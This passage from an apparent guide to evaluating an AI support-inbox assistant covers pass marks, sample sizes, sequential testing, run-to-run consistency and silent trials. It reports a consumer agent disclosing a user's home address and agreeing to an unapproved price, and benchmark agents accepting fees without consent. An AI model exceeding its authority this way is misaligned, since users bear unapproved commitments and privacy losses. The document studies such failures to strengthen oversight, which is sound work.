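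One inbox therefore needs two pass marks. If the managers applied the 6.25 per cent mark to everything, an assistant could miss all 50 urgent messages, an error rate of 5 per cent, and still pass. If they applied the 0.21 per cent mark to everything, staff would have to keep checking every draft until at most two in 1,000 were faulty. False alarms need no pass mark, because with these figures an error that wastes less than 1.25 minutes is never worth checking for, even if the assistant makes it every time.

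Under this formula, less effective checks raise the pass mark. If reviewers noticed only 40 per cent of errors, the mark for drafts would double to 12.5 per cent, and the company could stop checking sooner. The arithmetic is correct, because poor checks prevent less trouble, but the faulty replies would still reach customers, so it would often be better to improve the checks. If a better screen layout cut each check to 15 seconds, the mark would fall to about 1.6 per cent, and checking would be worth continuing for longer.

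### Where the calculation fails

Because the formula uses averages, it assumes that time saved on most messages can make up for losses on a few. That is wrong for irreversible harm, such as the assistant deleting a customer's only copy of some data. Averages also don't show whether errors are spread out or happen together. Missing one urgent message a week for a year gives about the same error rate as missing all 50 in a single week, but the second case could do far more damage because the company would face every outage at once.

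Counting only staff time also leaves out harm to third parties. A customer whose online shop is down all weekend may lose much more than the company spends on putting things right. The company benefits from fewer checks, but most of the loss falls on the customer, who never agreed to the arrangement. The managers can include customers' losses in *C*. If that raises *C* for a missed urgent message to the equivalent of 6,000 minutes, the pass mark drops to 0.02 per cent, or about one missed message every five weeks.

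Nobody can convincingly estimate the harm from some errors, such as revealing a customer's illness to her employer. The managers can instead use the formula to work out how small the harm would have to be to justify dropping the check. If the assistant made such an error once in 1,000 messages, the harm from each one would have to be equivalent to less than 1 / (0.8 × 0.001) = 1,250 minutes of work, or about 21 hours. The managers can probably agree that a leaked diagnosis is worse than that. If they can't agree, they should keep requiring a person to approve those messages or remove the permission that makes the error possible.

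### Parity with staff and outside benchmarks

Managers who distrust their cost estimates could instead require the assistant to do at least as well as the current staff. This standard, called parity, is easy to explain and doesn't require an estimate of what errors cost. It can be looser or stricter than a mark based on cost. Suppose the staff overlook three urgent messages a week and make mistakes in 2 per cent of their replies. Parity would allow the assistant to miss three urgent messages a week, compared with two under the cost mark, but to produce only 20 faulty drafts, compared with 62.

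A conflict like this is a reason to reconsider the estimates of how much harm a missed message does and how long checking takes. If three missed messages a week justify checking the assistant's sorting, they also justify having a second person check the staff's sorting, provided the harm, checking time and catch rate are the same. A company that has never considered a second reader either thinks a missed urgent message is less serious than losing 600 minutes or has been checking its staff too little.

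Requiring the assistant to match the staff's error rate also has problems. Many teams have no record of their own mistakes, so they would have to measure the staff's error rate as well as the assistant's. Even if the rates are equal, the assistant may do more harm, because it may repeat the same mistake on every similar message. Different people tend to make different mistakes, and a person who is unsure can ask a colleague.

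The managers could use an outside benchmark instead of estimating costs or measuring their staff, but they would be adopting somebody else's standard. Baqar and colleagues publish thresholds for moving from each tier to the next, but don't derive them from what an error costs, even in their own field. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which finds how little human involvement an agent needs to reach a success threshold, *T*. It starts with no help from the user and adds more in each round until the agent reaches *T*. They leave the value of *T* open, so the managers would still have to choose it. The evaluation also starts with the agent fully autonomous, which is reasonable on test tasks but not with real customers.

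For the support inbox, cost is the best basis for the pass marks because it reflects how much harm each mistake does. Parity is a useful check on the cost estimates, and benchmarks can help the managers decide which assistants to try.

### A separate mark for exceeding authority

An assistant can finish a task and still do something nobody agreed to. Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) includes the account of a user who let Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listing for a day. He says it gave a buyer his home address and agreed to a price he had never approved, and that he found out after the buyer had come and gone. A company that counted only completed sales might record this as a success.

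Wajo's blog post accompanies a paper of the same title, in which Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) score completion and overstepping on the same runs. They work for Wajo and were testing its product, a competing assistant called Fo. They built a simulated world of businesses and people, with websites, inboxes and phone lines, and used a language model to play the user and answer the assistant's questions.

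Some tasks contain a trap. The user might say "see what Dana thinks" about a draft he has not approved for sending, and the assistant should ask before it emails Dana. Each trap has a matched control that differs in one detail. In this control the user says yes and the assistant must send the message, so an assistant cannot do well by refusing to send anything. The graders check what arrived in each mailbox and what each business recorded, rather than rely on the assistant's account.

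| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Trap runs that met the goal without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 85% |
| Fo without its guardrails | 70% | 88% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with basic instructions | 64% | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with basic instructions | 51% | 72% | 56% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash with basic instructions | 50% | 59% | 48% |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 50% |

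The last column shows why the two scores should be read together. GLM 5.3 Flash met the goal in 77 per cent of the trap runs, but did so without a violation in only 48 per cent. In more than a third of its successes, it also did something the user had not agreed to. When a booking came with a new fee, the models with basic instructions tended to accept it and tell the user afterwards.

Fo's guardrails halved its violations without improving its judgement. Fo still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, but the guardrail held them back until the user had answered. The guardrails also had drawbacks. Fo went ahead in 91 per cent of the matched controls, compared with 94 to 95 per cent for the three models with basic instructions. On the trap tasks, the simulated user had to reply to Fo 0.82 times per run, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 times for those models. The privacy guardrail removed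 a detail that the user had asked Fo to share from most of the messages it changed.

The method is more useful to the managers than the ranking, because Wajo designed both the tasks and one of the competing assistants, and OpenClaw had fewer tools than Fo. The simulated user made the wrong decision 11 per cent of the time, although the researchers excluded the runs where its error changed a grade. They also read the ten violations the graders flagged for Fo and judged that none was a clear harm, but somebody outside the company should review them too. They did not measure how often such violations happen to real users.

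Olieslagers and colleagues report violations as counts, so that a high completion score can't make up for them. The managers can do the same. For the support inbox, they list as violations promising a refund, disclosing one customer's details to another, and trying to forward, close or delete a message. The pass mark for the trial is zero violations. If there is even one, the assistant can't move up a level until the managers know the cause, because these are mostly errors that the cost formula handles badly.

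They can also borrow the matched controls. In one test message, a customer writes from her registered address to ask for a copy of her invoice. In another, the same request comes from an unknown address. The assistant's draft reply should provide the invoice in the first case and ask for proof of identity in the second. If it asks for proof in both cases, it will exceed its authority less often but annoy many customers.

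### Fixing the marks before the results

Suppose the assistant misses four urgent messages a week, or 0.4 per cent of all messages. It fails, because the pass mark allows at most 0.21 per cent. A manager who likes the assistant then argues that a missed urgent message loses the company only 300 minutes. That raises the mark to 0.42 per cent, and the assistant passes. His estimate may be as good as the original, since few companies know this figure to within a factor of two. But if he chooses it after seeing the result, he can pick one that lets the assistant pass, so the trial no longer tests the assistant.

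After a disappointing month, even honest people tend to look harder at the failures than at the successes, and find that one message "wasn't really urgent" or that the holiday week was unusual. Having several measures to choose from makes this worse. If a poor assistant has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of five unrelated measures by luck, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least one.

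Olieslagers and colleagues guarded against this by stating, before any run, which violations were possible in each task and which comparison mattered most. The managers can do the same on one dated page, which should give their estimates of *c*, *d* and *C*, the marks that follow from them, which messages count, and who settles disputes about urgency.

The page should also list which move each mark applies to. The 6.25 and 0.21 per cent marks are for the move from approve-each to spot-checked, when staff stop reading every item. The move from silent to approve-each can have looser marks, because a person still sees each suggestion before it takes effect. For that move, the assistant mainly has to save staff more time than they spend checking its suggestions.

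The drawback of setting the marks early is that the managers know least about the assistant's mistakes at that point. If the trial reveals a serious kind of error that nobody anticipated, they should count it against the assistant even though the written criteria don't cover it. If they decide a mark was too strict, they can loosen it for the next trial, but the assistant then has to meet the new mark on new messages.

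## How many cases are enough

The managers of the support inbox have set two requirements for moving the assistant from approve-each to spot-checked. Fewer than 6.25 per cent of its drafts may be faulty, and fewer than 0.21 per cent of all messages may be urgent ones that it misses. A trial can only estimate these rates from the messages that happen to arrive, and a poor assistant can handle a few dozen of those without a mistake.

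### What 26 right answers out of 30 can show

An assistant that gets 26 of 30 decisions right has an observed success rate of 87 per cent. Its true rate, meaning the share it would get right over an endless run of similar decisions, may be higher or lower. A confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard version, the Wilson interval, includes every true rate *p* for which

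|observed rate − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of cases. The square root is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. The factor 1.96 makes the interval wide enough that, over many trials, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true rate. For 26 out of 30, the interval runs from about 70 to 95 per cent. Its width shrinks only with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

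The scheme that Baqar and colleagues published for software releases promotes an agent on samples of about this size:

| Promotion | Required result | Lowest passing result | True rates that fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From recommending to acting with approval | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions | 26 of 30 | 70% to 95% |
| From acting with approval to acting alone within limits | 90% approval over 50 actions | 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
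| From acting within limits to acting alone more broadly | 95% success over 100 deployments | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |
| The same promotion | No policy violation over 100 deployments | 0 of 100 | Up to about 3% violations |

An agent right 75 per cent of the time would pass the 30-decision test about one time in ten, while an agent right 90 per cent of the time would fail it about one time in six. The better agent would need about 200 decisions, 180 of them right, to get an interval wholly above 85 per cent.

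Thirty decisions may still be enough for the first promotion, because a person still approves every action afterwards. The last promotion is harder to defend, because it gives the agent its widest freedom on evidence that is consistent with three violations in every 100 deployments, or 30 a week in the support inbox. The 50-action test counts approvals, so a wrong action counts as a success if a hurried reviewer approves it.

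Baqar and colleagues' own case study does not test these thresholds. They promoted their agents on a fixed schedule, after two weeks at the lowest tier and two more at the next. They describe the results as "anonymized/simulated", and the agents' accuracy is 85.2 per cent in their table but 87.5 per cent in their text.

### When the assistant makes no errors at all

If an assistant errs on a share *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The managers want a clean record to be unlikely if the error rate is really as high as the pass mark. Taking 5 per cent as unlikely, they need (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives

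*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that after *n* cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which gives the 3 per cent for 100 clean deployments.

| | Faulty drafts | Missed urgent messages |
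|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 6.25%, or 1 in 16 | 0.21%, or 1 in 480 |
| Cases needed with no error | 47 | 1,437 |
| Rule-of-three estimate | 48 | 1,440 |
| Cases needed with one error | 75 | About 2,275 |
| Cases needed with two errors | 99 | About 3,020 |

The inbox produces 47 drafts in a couple of hours, but it takes about a week and a half to receive 1,437 messages, of which only about 72 are urgent. The managers need a separate calculation to decide how many urgent messages are enough to estimate the share the assistant catches, and that calculation belongs with measuring triage accuracy.

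Requiring a spotless record would fail many good assistants. One that gets 2 per cent of drafts wrong is well within the pass mark but has only a 39 per cent chance of producing 47 clean drafts in a row. One that misses a single urgent message a week, half the permitted number, has a 24 per cent chance of getting through 1,437 messages without a miss. A longer trial that allows some errors is fairer. If people judge a full week's 1,000 drafts, the assistant can produce up to 49 faulty ones and still pass. Over twelve weeks of mail, it can miss up to 16 urgent messages. An assistant that misses one a week would then pass about nine times in ten, and one exactly at the mark would pass about one time in 25.

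The 5 per cent figure is a convention, and the managers may choose another before the trial. If they accepted a 20 per cent chance of passing an assistant that is only at the mark, 25 clean drafts or 772 clean messages would be enough. That could be reasonable for drafts, where they can restore the checks if complaints rise.

### Checking the tally every day

These sample sizes assume that the managers decide in advance when to count, but in practice someone looks at the tally every evening. Suppose staff judge 200 drafts each working day from an assistant that gets 7 per cent wrong and should fail. After 20 days, the chance that its total error rate is below 6.25 per cent is about 3 per cent. The chance that the running rate falls below 6.25 per cent on at least one of the 20 evenings is about half. A manager who ends the trial on the first such evening would therefore pass this assistant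 about half the time.

Restarting the count after each error is worse. An assistant with 8 per cent faulty drafts has a 2 per cent chance of getting its first 47 right. If staff restart the count after each error, they have about an 81 per cent chance of finding 47 clean drafts in a row somewhere in a week of 1,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar warning about developers who run a programming agent several times, inspect the results and report the best run.

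In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a test that lets people check the results after every case. Managers first set an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and the risks they will take of failing an acceptable assistant and of promoting an unacceptable one. Suppose the rates are 2 and 8 per cent, and each risk is 5 per cent. The acceptable assistant is 0.98/0.92, or about 1.065, times as likely as the unacceptable one to produce a clean draft. The unacceptable assistant is four times as likely to produce a faulty one. The managers start at 1, multiply by 1.065 for every clean draft and divide by 4 for every faulty one. They promote the assistant if the running figure reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and fail it if the figure falls to 1/19.

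With no errors, the figure passes 19 at the 47th draft, because 1.065 multiplied by itself 47 times is a little over 19. Each error cancels the effect of about 22 clean drafts:

| Errors so far | Promote after this many drafts in all | Fail if the latest error comes within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | – |
| 1 | 70 | – |
| 2 | 93 | – |
| 3 | 116 | The first 22 drafts |
| 4 | 139 | The first 45 drafts |

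The test reaches a decision after an average of about 78 drafts for an assistant with a 2 per cent error rate, and about 50 for one with an 8 per cent rate. A fixed-length test with the same risks needs about 130. Assistants between the two rates take longest, averaging about 100 drafts near 4.4 per cent, and a few take much longer. Vasanthamani writes in *Statistical Quality Control*, lecture notes on factory inspection, that inspectors usually end such a test after a reasonable number of items. Managers should set that number beforehand and treat an undecided result as a reason to keep the assistant at its current level.

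Wald's test and the zero-error formula both give 47 by coincidence, since they answer different questions. Wald's test, as set up above, has about a one-in-six chance of promoting an assistant with exactly 6.25 per cent faulty drafts. To hold that risk to 5 per cent, the managers should make 6.25 per cent the unacceptable rate. The assistant then needs 67 drafts for promotion if it makes no errors, and about 26 more for each error.

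The two risks need not be equal either. By the estimates behind the pass marks, wrongly dropping the checks on an assistant with 8 per cent faulty drafts loses 280 minutes of staff time a week, while needlessly checking one with 2 per cent loses 680. Counting only staff time, the managers could therefore accept a somewhat higher risk of dropping the checks too early. But customers would bear part of that risk, which is a reason not to raise it much.

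### Related messages and easy weeks

All these formulas treat each message as an independent test, but support messages often share a cause. When a price changes, 30 customers may ask about it on the same day, and an assistant that has the new price will answer all 30 correctly. If those 30 are among the 47 clean drafts, the managers have only 18 independent cases, and the error rate could be as high as 15 per cent. Urgent messages cluster even more, because one outage can account for most of the 50 that arrive in a week.

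BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a standard for factory inspection, assumes that faults occur randomly and independently. Where one cause might produce several faults in the same item, it recommends counting the item once. The managers can extend this to messages and count each outage or price change as one case, which is crude but safe. A finer adjustment divides the number of messages by

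1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of messages in a typical group and *r* measures how alike the assistant's results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of five and *r* at 0.5, the divisor is 3. The 1,437 clean messages are then worth 479, and the managers need about 4,300.

Adding more cases to a trial will not help if they are all of the same easy kind. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten versions of each type of office task, each with different records and values. One agent succeeded on all ten versions for 69.4 per cent of the catalogue-ordering task types, but for none of the types that required reading or calculating a value on the screen. A month of catalogue orders would have revealed almost nothing about its ability to read or calculate those values.

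In the support inbox, an assistant might get 1 per cent of routine questions wrong and 20 per cent of complaints. In a quiet week, when 5 per cent of messages are complaints, about 2 per cent of its drafts would be faulty, and it would pass easily. After a bad software update, when 40 per cent are complaints, 8.6 per cent would be faulty. The number of weeks in the trial therefore matters as well as the number of messages, and the trial should include periods the company knows are difficult, such as the end of the billing month. If that isn't possible, the managers can count errors separately for each kind of message and weight the error rates by the mix they expect.

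### The same task attempted twice

Language models produce their output partly at random, so an assistant may handle a message correctly today and get the same one wrong tomorrow. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop-computer tasks. It succeeded at least once on about 78 per cent of the tasks and all ten times on about 36 per cent. The second figure describes what a user can depend on, but a vendor could truthfully quote the first.

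Researchers call the probability of succeeding on *k* attempts in a row pass^*k*. If an agent succeeds on *c* of *n* attempts at a task, they estimate it by dividing the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts. They then average over tasks. Eight successes in ten give 56/120, or 47 per cent, for three attempts in a row. In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70.2 per cent of single attempts and on all three attempts for 61.2 per cent of tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded three times in a row only 35 per cent of the time. It therefore succeeded nearly always or nearly never on most tasks, and its results varied on a smaller group.

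The group of tasks whose results vary between runs is larger for other agents and other kinds of work. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents on 108 professional tasks, five times each. Depending on the agent, 18 to 46 per cent of tasks received more than one grade (pass, partial or fail) across the five runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim and 0.10 when it tried the same claim again.

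Newer models have not clearly solved this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They measured consistency as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of five attempts at a task that succeed. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and close to 0 if it succeeds two or three times. Consistency remained low on average across all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The agent was set up in only one way for each of the two sets of tasks, so another setup might do better.

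Removing the randomness in how a model picks its words only partly fixes inconsistency. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did so, two smaller models became more consistent and a third became less so. Clearer instructions helped more. The share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed on all three attempts rose from 45 to 58 per cent after the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what would count as success. They based the new instructions on the scoring program, which a company cannot do, but the job statement for the support inbox serves the same purpose.

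Consistency can also mean making the same mistake every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analysis. On one type of task, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. On another type, if GPT-6 Astra solved a task at least once, it solved it all three times.

For the support inbox, the assistant usually handles each message once, so its error rate over many different messages already includes the effect of randomness, and the managers don't need to run every message five times. Running the same 72 urgent messages five times wouldn't give them 360 cases either, because there would still be only 72 different messages. Repeated runs are more useful after a mistake. If the assistant misses an outage report and someone rewrites the instructions, a correct answer on the next attempt proves little, because an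 assistant that still missed the report half the time could easily give one. It would get five in a row right only about 3 per cent of the time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes have serious consequences, with the minimum results fixed beforehand.

Comparing two assistants requires the same caution. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of programming agents and found that an agent's score on the whole test varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. A new version that scores two points higher on one run may be no better than the old one.

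### Errors too rare for a trial to rule out

The pass mark for violations, such as promising a refund, is zero. Four weeks without a violation, or 4,000 messages, would still be consistent with a rate of 3 in 4,000, which is 39 violations a year. The managers would need about 156,000 clean messages, or three years of mail, to show that the rate is below one a year. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score so that a good average cannot hide them.

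Engineers met this problem long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered software for uses such as airliners, where the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked what someone with no other knowledge of a program should conclude after it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

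*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for some time without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running that long again without one. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, an agent with 100 failure-free deployments has a one-in-two chance of another 100 and a one-in-eleven chance of another 1,000.

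Fixing errors as they appear doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the most common faults tend to show up first, leaving the rare ones. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time between failures rose from 289 units after 6,380 units of testing to 1,054 after 74,364, so nearly twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so they argue that only another long run without failures can show that the repair worked. The same applies if the managers rewrite the assistant's instructions after a violation.

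Evaluators know something about a model before they try it out. It may have a good record elsewhere, and its developer may have tested it carefully. Littlewood and Strigini accept such evidence in principle but show that it is rarely strong enough. If a development method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier products, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes in ten give 92 per cent, which is far too low for an airliner. A strong initial belief in the system would make up the difference, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on that belief, not on the test. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, also recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate reliability at this level.

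Some software is very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence came from many copies in service over a long time. An AI vendor with thousands of customers could pool their records, and a violation rate too low for one company to measure might be measurable in the combined data. But each customer has its own instructions, permissions and mail, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than another.

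Few support inboxes need to be as reliable as an airliner, and a few days of mail can be enough to show whether an assistant makes ordinary drafting errors too often. No practical trial could cover enough cases to show the same for violations, which is one more reason to block them through permissions.

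## Running the assistant silently on live work

The managers of the support inbox now have a job statement, two pass marks and a list of violations, so they can start the silent trial. Much of what has been published about such trials comes from hospitals. The two hospital models described below only interpret images, so they are easier to test than an assistant that sends messages or issues refunds, but the procedure is largely the same.

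### The procedure in order

1. Freeze the configuration that the managers recorded with the job statement. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the count starts again.
2. Connect the assistant to the live inbox with read-only access, so that it receives each message when the staff do.
3. Log every output: the urgency mark, the draft, the time each took, and any command that the permissions blocked.
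4. Ask people who have not seen the output to decide whether each message was urgent. Their answers are the reference labels.
5. Compare the log with the labels on a date fixed in advance.
6. Trace the errors to their causes and fix one cause at a time, checking each fix on the old messages.
7. Freeze the new configuration and repeat the trial on new messages. If someone designed a fix around particular failures, it will usually look better on those failures than on anything else.

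A silent run tests the connection as well as the model. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, it shows whether the inputs arrive reliably, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. Suppose that 2,000 messages reach the support inbox in the first fortnight, but the log has only 1,940 entries because the assistant fails on messages that contain only a screenshot. It misses four urgent messages among the 1,940, or 0.206 per cent, which is just inside the pass mark of 0.21 per cent. If six of the 60 lost messages were urgent, it missed ten in 2,000, or 0.5 per cent. The managers should therefore count the messages in the inbox rather than the entries in the log. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a similar check in medicine, which is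 to record how often a model encounters patients it does not support.

The labels can have gaps too. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes AI models that may be able to detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram. Doctors diagnose the disease with an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much, so researchers know the right answer only for patients whose doctors ordered one. A model that does well on those patients may do worse on everyone else. The support team would have the same problem if it labelled only the messages that staff had treated as urgent. It would never discover an urgent message that staff had missed, and if the assistant flagged one, the managers would count it as a false alarm. The labellers need to read all the messages, or at least a random sample of those that nobody treated as urgent.

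### A kidney model that failed its silent trial

Some infants have a kidney swollen with urine that does not drain properly. The swelling often clears up without treatment, but some of these children have an obstruction and need surgery. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) built a model that uses ultrasound images to tell the two groups apart, which could spare some children painful tests.

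They judged it mainly by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. In the support inbox, 50 urgent and 950 other messages a week make 47,500 pairs of one urgent and one other message, and an assistant with an AUC of 0.90 would rank the urgent message higher in 42,750 of them.

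The kidney model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on images from new clinic visits without showing its output to the doctors treating the children. Its AUC on these 523 kidneys was 0.50. At the researchers' chosen threshold, the model classed every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not. If doctors had been relying on it, it would have pointed towards surgery for every child.

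Kwong and colleagues suspected three causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different even after the same processing. They first gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, which raised the AUC to only 0.51. Removing age from this version gave 0.57, and removing side gave 0.54. The original image files were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. Running the new images through the same processing steps did not solve the problem, but saving them as JPEGs and loading them again raised the AUC to 0.85. A version that used only the images, without age or side, reached 0.84, so the file format caused nearly all of the failure.

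The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. In their abstract, they report an AUC of 0.85 to 0.91 "across two independent silent trial datasets". The 0.85 comes from the same 523 kidneys on which the model had failed, which they had also used to work out the repair, so only the 0.91 is a test on new cases. The AUC also doesn't show that, in the second trial, the model flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys while catching 97 per cent of the obstructed ones. The reference label was whether a child eventually had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

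Joshi and colleagues say that reviewing the differences between the two groups of patients beforehand could have saved the time spent on the silent trial. Such a review might have found the problem, but somebody would have had to think of comparing file formats, and the differences in age and side were more obvious explanations. The silent trial revealed the failure before anyone knew the cause. A support team could easily make a similar mistake by testing its assistant on old messages saved as plain text, when live mail arrives with signatures, quoted threads and attachments.

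### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

A silent trial can also help people choose a system's settings. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran commercial chest X-ray software in shadow mode at seven hospital trusts, which meant that hospital staff did not see its results. The software looks for 124 kinds of abnormality, and each hospital has to decide which of them should move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist to read. In June and July 2024, the software analysed 13,802 consecutive X-rays that family doctors had requested.

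Two months was too short to find out which of these patients had cancer, so the researchers measured sensitivity on earlier X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. They used the live X-rays to estimate how many would move up the queue.

| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Sensitivity on past cancers | Live X-rays moved up the queue | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 that were over five times as common in the cancer patients | 90.8% | 10.8% | 90.0% |
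| All 41 on a list of significant findings | 97.3% | 37.9% | 62.7% |
| 32 chosen by a group of clinicians | 95.9% | 21.6% | 79.1% |

Bramley and colleagues preferred the third setting. Compared with the first, it would have moved about 1,500 more X-rays up the queue over the two months and caught about seven more cancers if, as they assumed, 1 per cent of the patients had a cancer that an X-ray could show. Their estimate of specificity stayed between 78.7 and 79.9 per cent when they varied that assumption from 0.5 to 2 per cent.

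The sensitivity figures deserve more caution because all 1,282 past X-rays came from patients whose original report noted an abnormality that needed follow-up. They can't show whether the software would catch a cancer that a radiologist had overlooked. The researchers also report that 99.95 per cent of the X-rays left in the ordinary queue would be free of lung cancer. This is less impressive than it looks, since at 1 per cent prevalence the figure would be 99 per cent even if the software flagged nobody. The clinicians chose the 32 abnormalities using the same data that produced the results, so Bramley and colleagues describe the performance as calibration, not independent validation. Some of the paper's authors worked for the companies that supplied the software and the platform it ran on.

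When serious cases are rare, measuring sensitivity on old cases and workload on live ones is a reasonable compromise, but differences between the two groups can mislead. The cancer patients were about twelve years older on average, so their X-rays showed curved spines and thin bones more often. Choosing findings purely by statistics could have given priority to people with back problems. The support inbox gets 50 urgent messages a week, enough to measure ordinary sensitivity without old ones. For something rarer, such as reports of stolen passwords, the managers could add old messages and score them separately.

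### What published silent trials measure

Many silent trials lack a confirmed answer for each live case. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, a preprint (corresponding author Lana Tikhomirov, Adelaide University), covers work published from 2015 to 2025. It identified 891 articles and included 75. Nearly all the included papers reported technical measures such as AUC and the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true at the hospital, and they did so with widely varying thoroughness. The papers also focused less on the people who would use the system and how they would work with it.

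Medicine has no formal guidelines for silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduce Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration that is writing some. They want the trials to cover local fairness, patient involvement and fit with existing work, as well as accuracy. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes McCradden, who leads the project, as hoping that silent trials will become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine. Guidelines written for hospitals may not suit a support team, but the gap in the evidence is relevant to one, because accuracy figures are of little use if nobody has checked what the customers needed.

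### Choosing the weeks and adding odd cases

The Manchester run covered two summer months. Winter brings more chest infections, so the software would probably flag more X-rays then, just when radiologists are busiest. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a longer trial at a children's hospital, where a model silently predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. The researchers grouped the results by month, which can reveal a bad month that the six-month average would hide.

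For the support inbox, a twelve-week trial would cover the end of two or three billing months, and the managers should try to include a software release and a public holiday. If they expect to make fixes, they can spend two weeks looking for faults before the twelve weeks begin. Kwong and colleagues did something similar with their two trials.

Drafting needs fewer cases than sorting, so it could move to approve-each while sorting still runs silently. But staff can infer how urgent the assistant thought a message was from its draft, for example if the draft opens with an apology for an outage, so the people who set the urgency labels must not see the drafts.

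Even twelve weeks will not contain every kind of odd message. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for tests with deliberately difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before a system moves beyond the silent stage. The managers can write 30 or 40 difficult messages and put them through a copy of the inbox. These might include an empty message, a complaint in two languages, an outage report at the bottom of a long forwarded thread, and a message that gives the assistant orders. The results belong in a separate tally, because including them would distort the error rate for real mail.

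### What silence cannot show

Suppose the staff miss three urgent messages a week and the assistant misses two different ones. If the staff stay as careful as before and also act on every flag, they miss none. If they rely entirely on the assistant, they miss two, and if they ignore it, they miss three. If false alarms distract them, they may miss more than three. The silent log can't show which of these will happen, because it records what the assistant marked and what the staff did without its help.

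*High Time for Pathology AI* argues that a silent run in a laboratory cannot directly show that a system saves pathologists time. Joshi and colleagues treat an AI system's output as an intervention, like a drug, whose effect depends on how it changes people's decisions. Some problems can occur only when people use the system. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies and reports on medical AI after its development. The failures they list include extra work for staff and signs that people had deferred too readily to the system.

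A silent trial doesn't show how customers would react to the assistant's drafts. Customers see only the replies that staff send, so a vague draft never prompts a confused message. The assistant therefore always works from conversations that competent staff have kept on track, and managers don't learn how well it handles misunderstandings it has caused.
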